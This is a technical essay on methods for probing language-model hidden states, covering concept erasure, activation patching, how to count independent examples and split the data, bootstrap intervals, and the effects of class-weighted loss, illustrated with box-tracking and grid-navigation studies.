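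The usual way to remove a property is null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Null It Out*. Consider a probe with a single row of weights w, whose score for a hidden state h is w·h plus a constant. We work out how much of h points in the direction of w and subtract that part:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

With w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 10 and w·w is 25, so we subtract 10/25 = 0.4 times w from h and get h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, plus the constant. The same procedure gives every other hidden state this score, so the probe gives the same answer for all inputs. The change to h is small because h′ is the closest point to h with that score.

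A probe with several classes has several rows of weights, and the projection removes the part of h that lies in the span of these rows. The remainder lies in the null space of the weight matrix W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. The model then continues from the altered hidden state.

Tang and colleagues did this one layer at a time, using 100 single-operation texts for each kind of operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. Erasing the "removed" signal counted as a full success only if the removed object returned to the answer and the other objects in the box stayed in it. For PUT, the new object had to disappear from the answer and the original ones had to stay. The results for CodeLlama-13B were as follows.

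| Signal erased | At the object token | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| "removed", after REMOVE | the removed object returns, if the erasure is in an early layer | the removed object stays out of the answer |
| "exists", after PUT | partial success: the original objects often disappear too | the new object disappears and the others stay, in a few early layers |

The first row shows that the model does not necessarily use the signal at the token where probes are more accurate. Probes read "removed" more accurately at the box number than at the object token, but erasing the signal at the object token brought the object back, while erasing it at the box number did not. MOVE behaved like REMOVE for the box that an object leaves and like PUT for the box that it enters. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

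High probe accuracy at a token shows that the information has reached that token, but the model may use a copy elsewhere, as it apparently does with "removed".

In the partial failure in the second row, Tang and colleagues erased "exists" at the object token after PUT. In about 80% of the errors, the model named an object next to the correct one in the text. It usually still listed the right number of objects. The number of objects and their positions seem to reach the answer by routes that the erased signal does not control.

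### A removal that applies to every box

The object token comes before the box number, so a "removed" signal there cannot depend on that number. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model suppresses a removed object everywhere, whichever box the instruction names. This never causes an error in the original data because there is only one of each object, so removing it from its box is the same as removing it everywhere.

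Their account predicts mistakes in texts where the two differ. They wrote 300 texts for each of three situations:

- The instruction names the wrong box. The hat is in Box 3, the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the query asks about Box 3.
- Two boxes hold objects with the same name. There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the query asks about Box 3.
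- An object comes back. The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0, and the query asks about Box 0.

The correct answer in each case includes the hat, pill or peach. The fifth column below gives the share of texts in which the model left it out. The last column gives the share of those failures that Tang and colleagues could repair by erasing the "removed" signal at the object token, using the best single layer.

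| Situation | Model | Recall | Precision | Object wrongly left out | Repaired by erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong box named | CodeLlama-13B | 50% | 61% | 84% | 66% |
| wrong box named | Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| two objects with one name | CodeLlama-13B | 69% | 85% | 56% | 73% |
| two objects with one name | Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 85% | 27% | 74% |
| object comes back | CodeLlama-13B | 61% | 85% | 62% | 24% |
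| object comes back | Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 97% | 1% | 50% |

The second situation, with the two pills, is the cleanest test because a sensible reading of a faulty instruction can't explain the failures. In the first, a human reader might take "Box 0" for a mistake and remove the hat anyway, so some of the omissions could reflect such a reading. The erasure corrected about three quarters of the failures in the second situation in both models.

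The third situation fits the account less well. Llama-3.1-70B almost never lost track of the peach when it was put back, so the larger model must have some way to let a later PUT override an earlier REMOVE. The 50% in the last row means little because it is based on at most four texts. The failure was common in CodeLlama-13B, but erasure repaired only 24% of cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the two operations in the right order, which erasing one signal can't fix.

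Most of this table would be hard to explain if the model did not use the "removed" signal at the object token. The failures also occur without any change to the hidden states, so they support the account without relying on erasure. Erasure can make an unused signal look used, or a used signal look unused.

### When erasure finds an effect that isn't there

Changing a hidden state along a probe's direction may damage information other than the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on unrelated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

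Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers. The first encodes whether an object was removed, and the second encodes something else that the model uses. The hidden states are (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1) for removed objects, and (−1, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for the others. The sign of the first number always gives the correct label.

A probe that used only this number would have its border at a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. Giving both numbers equal weight increases that distance to 1.41. Some training methods maximize this distance, and ordinary probe training tends towards the same solution on data like these if it runs long enough. The resulting weights are proportional to (1, 1), and projecting them out turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which reverses the sign of the second number. The model's answer may therefore change even if the model never used the first number,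 and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it did.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mixture in a real probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true. They split the hidden states into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive.

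Removing 16 features in both groups flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The direction of a probe's weights is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a hidden state the model relies on.

In the box task, the second condition for success helps rule out general damage to the hidden state, because the model still listed the other objects after a successful erasure of "removed". However, in the training texts, "removed" at the object token occurs only with the verbs "Remove" and "Move", so the erasure may have deleted a trace of the verb rather than a separate tag attached to the object. The prediction would be the same in either case, because the verb does not name a box.

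### When erasure misses an effect

The result at the box number is negative, and negative results need more support. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that after a single projection, a new probe can often recover the property from other directions. They therefore repeatedly train a probe and project out the directions it uses, until no linear probe beats the majority class.

In one of their tests, a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-biased words from female-biased words using their vectors. After 35 rounds of removing linear information, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a two-layer network still reached 85.0%. *LEACE* (2023) later gave a formula that removes the linear information directly, with the smallest possible change to the vectors. A model is not linear, so it might use the information that either method leaves behind.

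The way an experimenter trains the probe can also send the erasure in the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear probes that predict a number and minimise the squared error. If we describe the hidden states by directions that vary independently of one another, such a probe gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

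where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe mostly follows the direction that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, they become 0.48 and 0.01.

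Emneby and colleagues found this problem in Llama-2-7B with probes for a person's year of birth. They replaced the hidden state's component along the probe's direction with that of another person and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A suitable penalty reduced it to 7.1, although the penalised probe predicted birth years less accurately. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output, not by the probe's accuracy.

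Tang and colleagues trained their ternary probes without such a penalty, so their box-number probes might point in a direction that the model ignores, even though it uses "removed" along another direction. But those probes are classifiers, and they were trained for only five passes through the data, which limits how much weight can build up on directions that hardly vary.

The other row of the intervention table gives better evidence. The same method at the same token worked for "exists", so the box-number probes can find directions that affect the model's output. Tang and colleagues also tried stronger interventions on "removed" at the box number. They erased it across many layers at once, in case later layers restored it, pushed the hidden state to the opposite side of the probe's decision boundary, and strengthened "exists". None of these interventions brought the removed object back.

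Pushing a signal to its opposite is a useful addition because *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that replacing a property with another value works more completely and reliably than erasing it. Tang and colleagues' attempts all relied on directions from their own probes, so the model could still be using "removed" at the box number in a form those probes don't capture. The simpler explanation is that the model relies on the object token.

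A claim that a model doesn't use some information also applies only to a particular output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next word. The average score fell from 103 to 41, and the next word never changed. The information could still matter for a later word or a different question. Likewise, the "removed" signal at the box number might affect some answer other than a list of the box's contents.

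### Copying hidden states from another input

Activation patching needs no probe, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a direction. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts black shapes. They copied the hidden state for one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although linear probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of hidden state with over 90% accuracy, but copying that state had no effect. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a hidden state is irrelevant to the answer.

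Arghal and colleagues tried patching on their grid task. They moved the agent or the goal to create a second grid whose best actions all differed from the first grid's, and kept only pairs that GPT-OSS-20B solved. They copied hidden states at the tokens for the whole grid, at the changed cells only, or at the tokens just before and just after the model's reasoning. In 456 runs that patched a single layer, the model's action never changed.

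Copying the hidden states at all layers at once did change the action, but only at the grid's own tokens or immediately before the answer. The change at the grid's tokens is almost inevitable, because information about the grid reaches later tokens only through those hidden states, and replacing them all amounts to giving the model the other grid. In 144 control runs where both grids had the same best action, the action did not change, which suggests that the copying itself did no damage.

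Arghal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the relevant information is spread over many layers. Their two-layer probe reconstructed up to three quarters of the grid from a single layer's hidden states just before the model began to reason. Yet copying the hidden states from that point, one layer at a time, never changed a move. The reconstructed map may match what the model uses to navigate, but these experiments don't show that the model reads the map from the hidden states that were probed.

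## Counting independent examples, splitting the data and stating uncertainty

A probe can fail because the hidden state lacks the information or because the probe had too few training examples to learn to find it. In the box study the global probes failed and the local probes succeeded, so we need to know whether both had the same number of independent examples to learn from. We can't tell this from the number of training sentences, because many of them describe the same world.

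### From sentences to worlds

Tang and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of twelve operations. They saved the text after every operation and paired it with a query about each of the seven boxes, which gives 5,000 × 12 × 7 = 420,000 "sentences" (a text plus one query). They used 45% of the data for training, 10% for development and 45% for testing. For the global and local probes, they drew random subsets of "around 700 (around 5K sentences)". Since 700 × 7 = 4,900, each subset probably contained about 700 worlds with all seven queries for each. They don't state this explicitly, so the counts below are estimates.

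Eight of the 100 objects are in boxes at the end of the worked example. If that is typical, the watch is in a box in 700 × 8/100 = 56 worlds, and in a given box, such as Box 1, in 56/7 = 8.

For each of the 56 worlds, exactly one of the seven queries names the box with the watch. The local probe therefore gets 56 "yes" examples from 56 different worlds. The global probe also gets 56 sentences with the label "Box 1", but they come from only eight worlds, with seven sentences from each.

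| Probe for the watch | Label | Sentences | Distinct worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| global | Box 1 (and likewise for each other box) | 56 | 8 |
| global | none | 4,508 | 644 |
| local | yes | 56 | 56 |
| local | no | 4,844 | 700 |

By this estimate, the global probe has one seventh as many independent examples per positive class. This is the low end of the range, because the query changes the final hidden state in each of the seven copies, and the probe can learn from these differences to ignore the query. But all seven copies describe the same arrangement of objects, so they add little information about how hidden states represent "watch in Box 1" in other texts.

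Eight is also an average, so with ordinary random variation about 30 of the 700 object–box pairs would occur in three worlds or fewer. The text generator's settings suggest about nine objects per starting world instead of eight, which would raise both counts slightly and leave the ratio at seven.

Tang and colleagues may instead have drawn the 4,900 sentences one by one from the 189,000 in the training split. This would matter more, because the sentences would then come from about 4,500 different worlds. The label "Box 1" would have examples from about 52 of those worlds, and the global probe's disadvantage would almost disappear. Anyone who reuses these figures should first check how the study's released code samples the sentences.

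### More dimensions than examples

A hidden state has 5,120 entries in CodeLlama-13B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. A binary probe on CodeLlama-13B therefore has 5,121 parameters, including the bias, to fit with about 4,900 sentences.

To see the problem, suppose we want the probe to give each training example i a score yᵢ of our choice:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ.

A linear probe on d-dimensional hidden states has d weights and a bias, so matching a given score on each of n examples means solving n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the hidden states have no special relation to one another, a solution exists for any scores. We can choose +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", so the probe can fit the training data perfectly even if the labels are random. In a plane, for example, straight lines can divide three points in all eight possible ways, unless the points lie on one line.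 With 2(d + 1) examples, or about 10,000 for CodeLlama-13B, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings.

Training accuracy is therefore almost uninformative here. Many sets of weights fit the 700 worlds, and most rely partly on chance patterns in those worlds. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of logistic probes on language-model embeddings, varied the number of examples while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The ratio of examples to dimensions accounted for the main trend in accuracy on new data. For CodeLlama-13B in the box study, this ratio is 0.96 if we count sentences as examples and 0.14 if we count worlds.

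The usual remedy is regularisation, the kind of penalty that Emneby and colleagues added to their birth-year probes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains its probes to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ) + α‖w‖²,

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger α makes it expensive to fit each accident with its own combination of weights. That study chose α on separate development data. Tang and colleagues used no penalty for their global and local probes and trained them for 64 passes, or roughly 320 updates on 4,900 sentences. As with the ternary probes, the limited number of passes was the only restraint on the weights.

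Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had 784 questions and hidden states with 2,048 entries. Kazei used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce each hidden state to 16 numbers, so the probe had 17 numbers to fit instead of 2,049. Kazei computed the 16 directions from only the training part of each split to keep the test questions from influencing them. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) found that probes on all directions of an image network's features can overfit wrong labels, and recommends a similar restriction as a diagnostic.

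But PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the information the probe needs. Sixteen directions probably can't hold the locations of 100 possible objects. An experimenter should try several numbers of directions, as Kazei did from 4 to 64, before treating a low score as a finding about the model.

The probes for the 100 objects could also share parameters. Separate global probes have 100 × 8 × 5,120 ≈ 4.1 million weights, and the peach's placements don't help to train the watch probe. Instead, one matrix common to all objects could reduce the hidden state to 50 numbers, and each object could have its own 8-way probe on those numbers. This takes 50 × 5,120 + 100 × 8 × 50 = 296,000 weights, and all 5,600 placements in the 700 worlds help to train the matrix. The whole probe is still linear in the hidden state. The design helps if the model encodes the locations of different objects along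 overlapping directions, and can hurt otherwise. Simply attaching the object's name to the hidden state would fail for the same reason that attaching a cell's coordinates did in the grid study.

Giving rare labels more weight in the loss is no substitute for any of this, because it adds no new worlds.

### Splitting by world and by sequence

All queries about one world belong on the same side of the split. If an experimenter shuffles the sentences individually and sends 45% of them to training, the chance that training includes at least one of the six other queries about a test sentence's world is 1 − 0.55⁶, or 97%. Those queries have the same global labels, so a probe that has only memorised the world will get the test sentence right. Local labels differ from query to query, so this leak would help local probes much less.

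Worlds from the same sequence also overlap. Consecutive texts differ by one operation, which changes at most two boxes, and the watch may stay in Box 1 for most of the twelve steps. The safe way to split the data is therefore by whole sequence.

In their original data, Kim and Schuster also gave every starting arrangement a signature that lists the number of objects in each box, such as 2111111, and let no signature appear in both training and evaluation. This stops a model from solving a new text by putting new nouns into a pattern it has already seen.

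Every class also has to appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can't learn a class that is missing from the training set, and recall is undefined (0/0) for a class that is missing from the test set. With only 700 worlds and a fifth of them held out, each object–box pair would occur in 1.6 test worlds on average, and about 140 of the 700 pairs would occur in none. Each world contains about eight objects, so the pairs can't be balanced one at a time. The experimenter can instead draw many random splits of whole sequences and, before training any probe, pick one that gives every pair a minimum count. In a synthetic task, generating more worlds is even easier.

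### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

Suppose that the probes at 40 layers all have a true recall of 50%, and that we measure each on 56 positives. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, at 64%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller. Averaging over 100 objects before choosing a layer would also reduce the inflation, to less than two percentage points under the same assumptions. Choosing the best layer separately for each object would restore the full inflation.

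Kazei selected the best of 29 layers and warns that this choice alone could produce an advantage of a couple of points over the baselines. For the smallest data set, with 153 questions, accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28 was within one standard deviation of the peak at layer 7, so that peak is not evidence that layer 7 is better than the others in that range.

Nested selection avoids the problem by using only the training data to make every choice. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained one probe for each combination of layer and token position, compared them on a held-out 20% of the training set, and evaluated only the best one on the test set, once. The same rule applies to the penalty strength and the number of PCA directions. It would also apply to Tang and colleagues' choice of the final "the" over other tokens, and their 10% development split is large enough for that comparison.

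With little data, a single validation set may be too small to choose a layer well. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used nested cross-validation to probe a model that had to decide whether to speak up in a conversation. This method splits the data several times and repeats the layer search within each training part. Different splits may lead to different layers, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the search.

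### An interval from resampled worlds

The bootstrap puts an interval around a score. We draw 700 worlds at random with replacement from a test set of 700, so some worlds appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn world keeps all seven of its queries. We recompute the recall, repeat the process 1,000 times, and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose that the local probe for the watch finds 35 of its 56 positives. Its recall is 62.5%, close to the 63% that Tang and colleagues report for the local probes as a group. Each positive comes from a different world, so the ordinary formula gives almost the same answer as the bootstrap:

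standard error = √(0.625 × 0.375 / 56) = 0.065,

interval = 0.625 ± 1.96 × 0.065, or about 50% to 75%.

If the global probe for the label "Box 1" gives the same answer to all seven queries about each world and is right for five of the eight worlds, it is also right on 35 of 56 sentences.

| What we resample | Local probe, "yes" | Global probe, "Box 1" |
|---|---|---|
| sentences | 50% to 75% | 50% to 75% |
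| worlds | 50% to 75% | 25% to 100% |

If the probe's answers within a world all agree, resampling sentences counts one success as seven, and the resulting interval is far too narrow. More generally, the effective number of positives is roughly 56/(1 + 6r), where r is the correlation between the probe's successes on two queries about the same world. This gives 8 for r = 1, 14 for r = 0.5 and 56 for r = 0.

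Pooling all 100 objects gives a much narrower interval, but we should still draw whole worlds because the eight or so objects in each world share one text. To compare two probes, we score both on the same drawn worlds and compute an interval for the difference between their scores.

These intervals treat the trained probe as fixed, so they leave out the variation that would come from training it on different data. To show this variation in some comparisons, Kazei refit the probe on 30 random subsamples and reported the lowest and highest results. The unit of observation changes again for claims about training methods. When Mendi and Bent compared two ways of rewarding their model, results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. They therefore counted each training run as one observation, however many test examples it had.

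### Learning curves for a failed probe

A wide interval shows that the test set is too small, but a probe trained on too little data can score poorly even when the interval is narrow. A learning curve can reveal this problem. It is made by training the same probe on increasing numbers of worlds and scoring each version on the same test set.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent options they don't end up choosing, shows how much this can matter. Its original probe had 2,625 worlds from 226 families to learn from, against 5,376 dimensions. In a follow-up, the score on one of its controls rose steeply with the number of training worlds:

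| Training worlds | Score |
|---|---|
| about 218 | 0.394 |
| 421 | 0.621 |
| 852 | 0.752 |

More data raised the score to 0.886 on families of worlds the probe had never seen. Someone who stopped at 218 worlds might have concluded that the information was mostly absent. The study also notes that success on these controls doesn't guarantee that the probe could detect every other kind of content.

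For the box task, the curve could start at 175 worlds and double from there. The full training split contains 2,250 sequences and 27,000 worlds, almost 39 times the estimated subset, so each object–box pair would occur in about 300 worlds in the full split. Tang and colleagues used the full split for their ternary probes to get more examples of "exists" and "removed". Each step should add whole sequences, and several random subsets of each size would show how much of the rise is due to chance. *RAPTOR* used five subsets at each of six sizes.

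A lack of examples is a poor explanation for the failure if the global score stays flat from 700 to 27,000 worlds. But if the score is still rising at 27,000, we can conclude little about the model from the failure at 700.

A check that takes less work is to retrain the local probe with only eight of the 56 "yes" examples for each object, which matches the estimated count for one box in the global probe. If recall drops sharply, eight worlds are too few even for a signal the model is known to carry. If recall stays high, eight can be enough, although the model might encode the contents of all seven boxes more weakly than those of the one box in the query, and the global probe would then need more.

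## Training when most labels are "not here": weighted cross-entropy

If the worked example is typical, the watch is in no box in 92% of worlds, and each box holds it in only about 1.1%. A probe can therefore get a good score by always answering "none". Many experimenters change the training loss to prevent this, which also affects what the probe's answers mean.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p(yᵢ) over the N training examples, where p(yᵢ) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. An example has a loss of 0 if this probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

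A global probe that gives all eight answers the same probability has a loss of log 8, or 2.08. Suppose that it still ignores the hidden state but always gives "none" a probability of 0.92 and each box a probability of 0.0114. The penalty is then 0.083 when the watch is in no box and 4.47 when it is in one, so

loss = 0.92 × 0.083 + 0.08 × 4.47 = 0.43.

The probe has cut its loss by 79% without using any information from the model, and its top answer is "none" for every text. The same method cuts the local probe's loss by 91%, from 0.69 to 0.06.

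With plain cross-entropy, a probe still lowers its loss by giving Box 1 a high probability when the hidden state makes it nearly certain that the watch is there. But weaker evidence can improve the probe's estimate without improving its accuracy or recall. If the hidden state raises the probability of Box 1 from 1% to 30%, the probe's top answer may well still be "none".

### Giving every class the same total weight

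The standard remedy is to multiply each example's penalty by a weight that depends on its correct class:

loss = −(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) log p(yᵢ), with w_c = N / (K n_c).

Here K is the number of classes and n_c is the number of training examples in class c. The examples of class c have a total weight of n_c × N/(K n_c) = N/K, which is the same for every class. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) used these inverse-frequency weights in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, through the "balanced" setting of the Python library scikit-learn. Tang and colleagues also weighted their probes by inverse class frequency.

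With the estimated 4,900 training sentences, the weights for the watch would be as follows.

| Probe | Class | Sentences | Weight | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| global | each box | 56 | 10.94 | 80 to 1 |
| global | none | 4,508 | 0.136 | |
| local | yes | 56 | 43.75 | 87 to 1 |
| local | no | 4,844 | 0.506 | |
| mention | yes | 441 | 5.56 | 10 to 1 |
| mention | no | 4,459 | 0.549 | |

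With weighting, a global probe that always gives "none" a probability of 0.92 no longer does better than one that gives every class equal probability. Its loss is 3.92, compared with 2.08 for equal probabilities. Training starts from roughly equal probabilities, so a weighted probe doesn't have to use its first steps to learn that most objects are absent.

The formula above divides the total weighted penalty by the number of examples, while PyTorch's cross-entropy function by default divides it by the sum of their weights. The two agree over the whole training set, where the weights add up to N, but they differ in small batches. A batch of 1,024 sentences contains about 12 "yes" examples for the watch on average. If a batch contains only six, its weights add up to 777, and dividing by 777 instead of 1,024 makes every penalty in that batch about a third larger.

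The choice also matters if someone leaves K out of the formula. Dividing by the number of examples then makes the global loss eight times as large, which makes any penalty on large probe weights eight times weaker relative to the loss. Dividing by the sum of the examples' weights cancels the factor of eight.

For a class with no training examples, the weight formula divides by zero. Scikit-learn counts only the classes that occur in the training labels, so the probe has no output for the missing class and can never predict it. A probe with eight fixed outputs has an output for the missing class, but every training example pushes its score down, whatever weight the class is given. It is sensible to set that weight to zero and report the class as untested.

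With an average of eight worlds per object–box pair, there is about a one in five chance that at least one of the 700 pairs never occurs in training. About two pairs would occur in exactly one world. For each of these pairs, the seven sentences from that world would each have a weight of 87.5, and a single arrangement of objects would account for one eighth of the probe's total loss weight.

### What a weighted probe estimates

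Consider all cases with the same hidden state h, and let p(c|h) be the share of them in which c is the correct label. If the probe gives class c a probability of q_c, its expected weighted loss for these cases is

−Σ w_c p(c|h) log q_c.

Raising q_c slightly lowers this loss at a rate of w_c p(c|h)/q_c. If the rate were higher for one class than for another, shifting some probability towards the first would reduce the loss. At the optimum, all the rates are therefore equal, which means that

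q_c = w_c p(c|h) / Σ w_k p(k|h),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Without weights, the best output is the true probability. With inverse-frequency weights, it is proportional to p(c|h) divided by the prevalence of c. By Bayes' rule, this is what the probability would be if all classes were equally common.

In a binary probe, let p be the true probability of "yes" and π its prevalence. The weighted probe answers "yes" when

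p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π), which simplifies to p > π.

For the watch, the threshold is 56/4,900, or 1.1%, instead of 50%. If the true probability for a hidden state is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. The weights multiply these odds by 86.5, so the probe outputs 82% and answers "yes", even though that is wrong 19 times out of 20.

This is a reasonable rule if a missed watch is about 87 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the aim is high balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls of all classes. It is a poor rule for listing what a box contains. Suppose a weighted probe has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, where specificity is the share of "no" cases that the probe labels "no". It finds about 50 of the 56 positives and gives 242 false alarms among the 4,844 negatives, so

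precision = 50/(50 + 242) = 0.17.

A probe can reach numbers like these with very little information. Of the 441 sentences that mention the watch, 56 (12.7%) ask about the box that contains it. If a hidden state encoded only whether the text mentions the watch, an unweighted probe would always predict "no", because 12.7% is below 50%. A weighted probe would predict "yes" for every mention, with 100% recall and 12.7% precision.

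A quick check on any pair of scores is to divide recall by precision, which gives the ratio of "yes" answers to true cases. This ratio is about five in the example with 242 false alarms. When Tang and colleagues read the local probe at the query's box number in CodeLlama-13B, recall was 36% and precision 9%, so there were four times as many "yes" answers as objects in the box. At the final "the", recall was 63% and precision 57%, a ratio of 1.1.

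If both probes had the same weights, the strength of the evidence could explain the difference. When the evidence is weak, many more objects have probabilities between 1.1% and 50% than when it is strong, and an ideal weighted probe predicts "yes" for all of them. Part of the low precision at the box number may therefore come from the weights. A probe trained without them would probably have had higher precision and even lower recall.

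### Blurred maps in the grid study

The same effect applies to the grid study, where a probe reconstructed a map from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues upsampled the rarer classes by repeating their examples until each class was as large as the largest one. A cell that appears 50 times in the training data counts 50 times in the loss, which has the same average effect as including it once with a weight of 50.

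Their two-layer probe had high recall but low precision for the agent and the goal. They concluded that the model encodes only a coarse map and treated its blur as a sign that the agent was uncertain about positions, but upsampling alone can produce such a blur.

Suppose a grid has an average of 50 open cells and one agent. After upsampling, the probe predicts "agent" over "open" when the true probability of "agent" exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The table compares two kinds of hidden state, one that narrows the agent's position to a block of nine cells and one that nearly determines it.

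| What the hidden state reveals | Cells labelled "agent" without upsampling | Cells labelled "agent" with upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| each of nine cells has a probability of 11% | none (recall 0%) | all nine (recall 100%, precision 11%) |
| one cell has 80%, its eight neighbours 2.5% each | one (recall 80%, precision 80%) | all nine (recall 100%, precision 11%) |

With upsampling, the two hidden states produce the same blurred map, although one is far more informative. The recall and precision of such a map therefore don't measure how precisely the model encodes the agent's position.

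Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each grid size, and the results fit this explanation. These probes had higher precision than the general probe for the agent and the goal at every size, but much lower recall on the larger grids. The paper mentions upsampling only for the general probe. If the size-specific probes were trained without it, we would expect this trade-off even if both kinds of probe had the same information available. Otherwise, the trade-off needs another explanation.

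Upsampling affects two of the study's other measures less. To locate the agent, Arghal and colleagues picked the cell with the highest probability of "agent". Upsampling raises the probability of that label in every cell, so most of its effect cancels when we compare cells. Some remains because the likely alternatives, such as "wall" and "open", have different weights. They also measured the distance in rows plus columns between the chosen cell and the true one. The average stayed below 2 even on 15 by 15 grids. Always choosing the centre would give an average of about 6.5 if the agent were equally likely to be in any cell inside the outer wall.

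The hidden states therefore contain the agent's approximate position in a form that the two-layer probe can decode. The blurred maps don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from the probe.

### When the weights stop mattering

The derivation assumes that the probe can reach the ideal output for every hidden state and that its training examples reflect the true probabilities. Neither assumption holds when the probe can separate the training data perfectly, and the weights can then lose all effect.

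Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. For an example that the probe already classifies correctly by a wide margin, the penalty is approximately e^(−m). A weight of 87 turns this into

87 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.47)),

so it acts like a reduction of the margin by 4.47. On separable data, training without a penalty on large weights can lower the loss forever by scaling up all the scores. Once the margins are in the hundreds, a difference of 4.47 hardly matters.

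Take 87 "no" examples at −1 on a line and a single "yes" example at +1. The probe's score is ah + b, and its border lies where the score is zero. With inverse-frequency weights, the best border is always at 0, halfway between the two groups. Without weights, the 87 examples push it towards the single one, but less and less as the slope a grows:

| Slope a | Border without weights | Border with weights |
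|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0 |

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this fading in neural networks. Class weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most ratios between 256 to 1 and 1 to 256 gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. A penalty on large network weights restored part of the effect, so they asked how to choose that penalty once the class weights are fixed. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading.

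*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison with simple models, including linear ones. On separable data, the decision boundaries converged to the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides, whatever the weights. On data that a linear model could not separate, the weights still affected the boundary at the end of training.

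In principle, the box probes can separate the classes because they have enough parameters to fit almost any labels, so with unlimited training the class weights would stop mattering. But Tang and colleagues stopped after 64 passes through the data, or about 320 steps. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, which typically changes each parameter by no more than about 0.001 per step, or about 0.3 in total. Such changes can still produce large scores when summed over the 5,120 entries of a CodeLlama-13B hidden state, depending on the size of the entries.

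The local probe at the final "the" made about as many "yes" predictions as there were true cases. The effect of the class weights might already have faded, but strong evidence in the hidden state would produce the same result. To find out, one could train the probe with and without class weights, once for 64 passes and once for many more. If the two versions agree on the test set after 64 passes, the class weights did not affect the reported score. Accuracy on the training data, measured separately for each class, is an indication that takes less compute to obtain, since the effect can fade only once the probe classifies nearly all of that data correctly.

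### Resampling, thresholds and logit adjustment

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. To balance the watch's local labels by upsampling, we would repeat each of the 56 "yes" examples about 87 times. The average loss is the same as with weights, but a batch of 1,024 now contains about 512 "yes" examples instead of 12, so the training steps vary less. Each pass through the data takes about twice as many steps, so 64 passes mean about twice as much training. We would have to split the data before repeating examples, or copies of the same sentence would end up in both the training and test sets.

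The opposite method is to keep all 56 "yes" examples and only 56 of the 4,844 "no" examples. This leaves 112 examples to fit 5,121 parameters. It also discards nearly all of the most useful negatives, which are those where the watch is in a box other than the one in the query. Only about four of the 56 remaining negatives would be like this, so the probe might learn to detect any mention of the watch.

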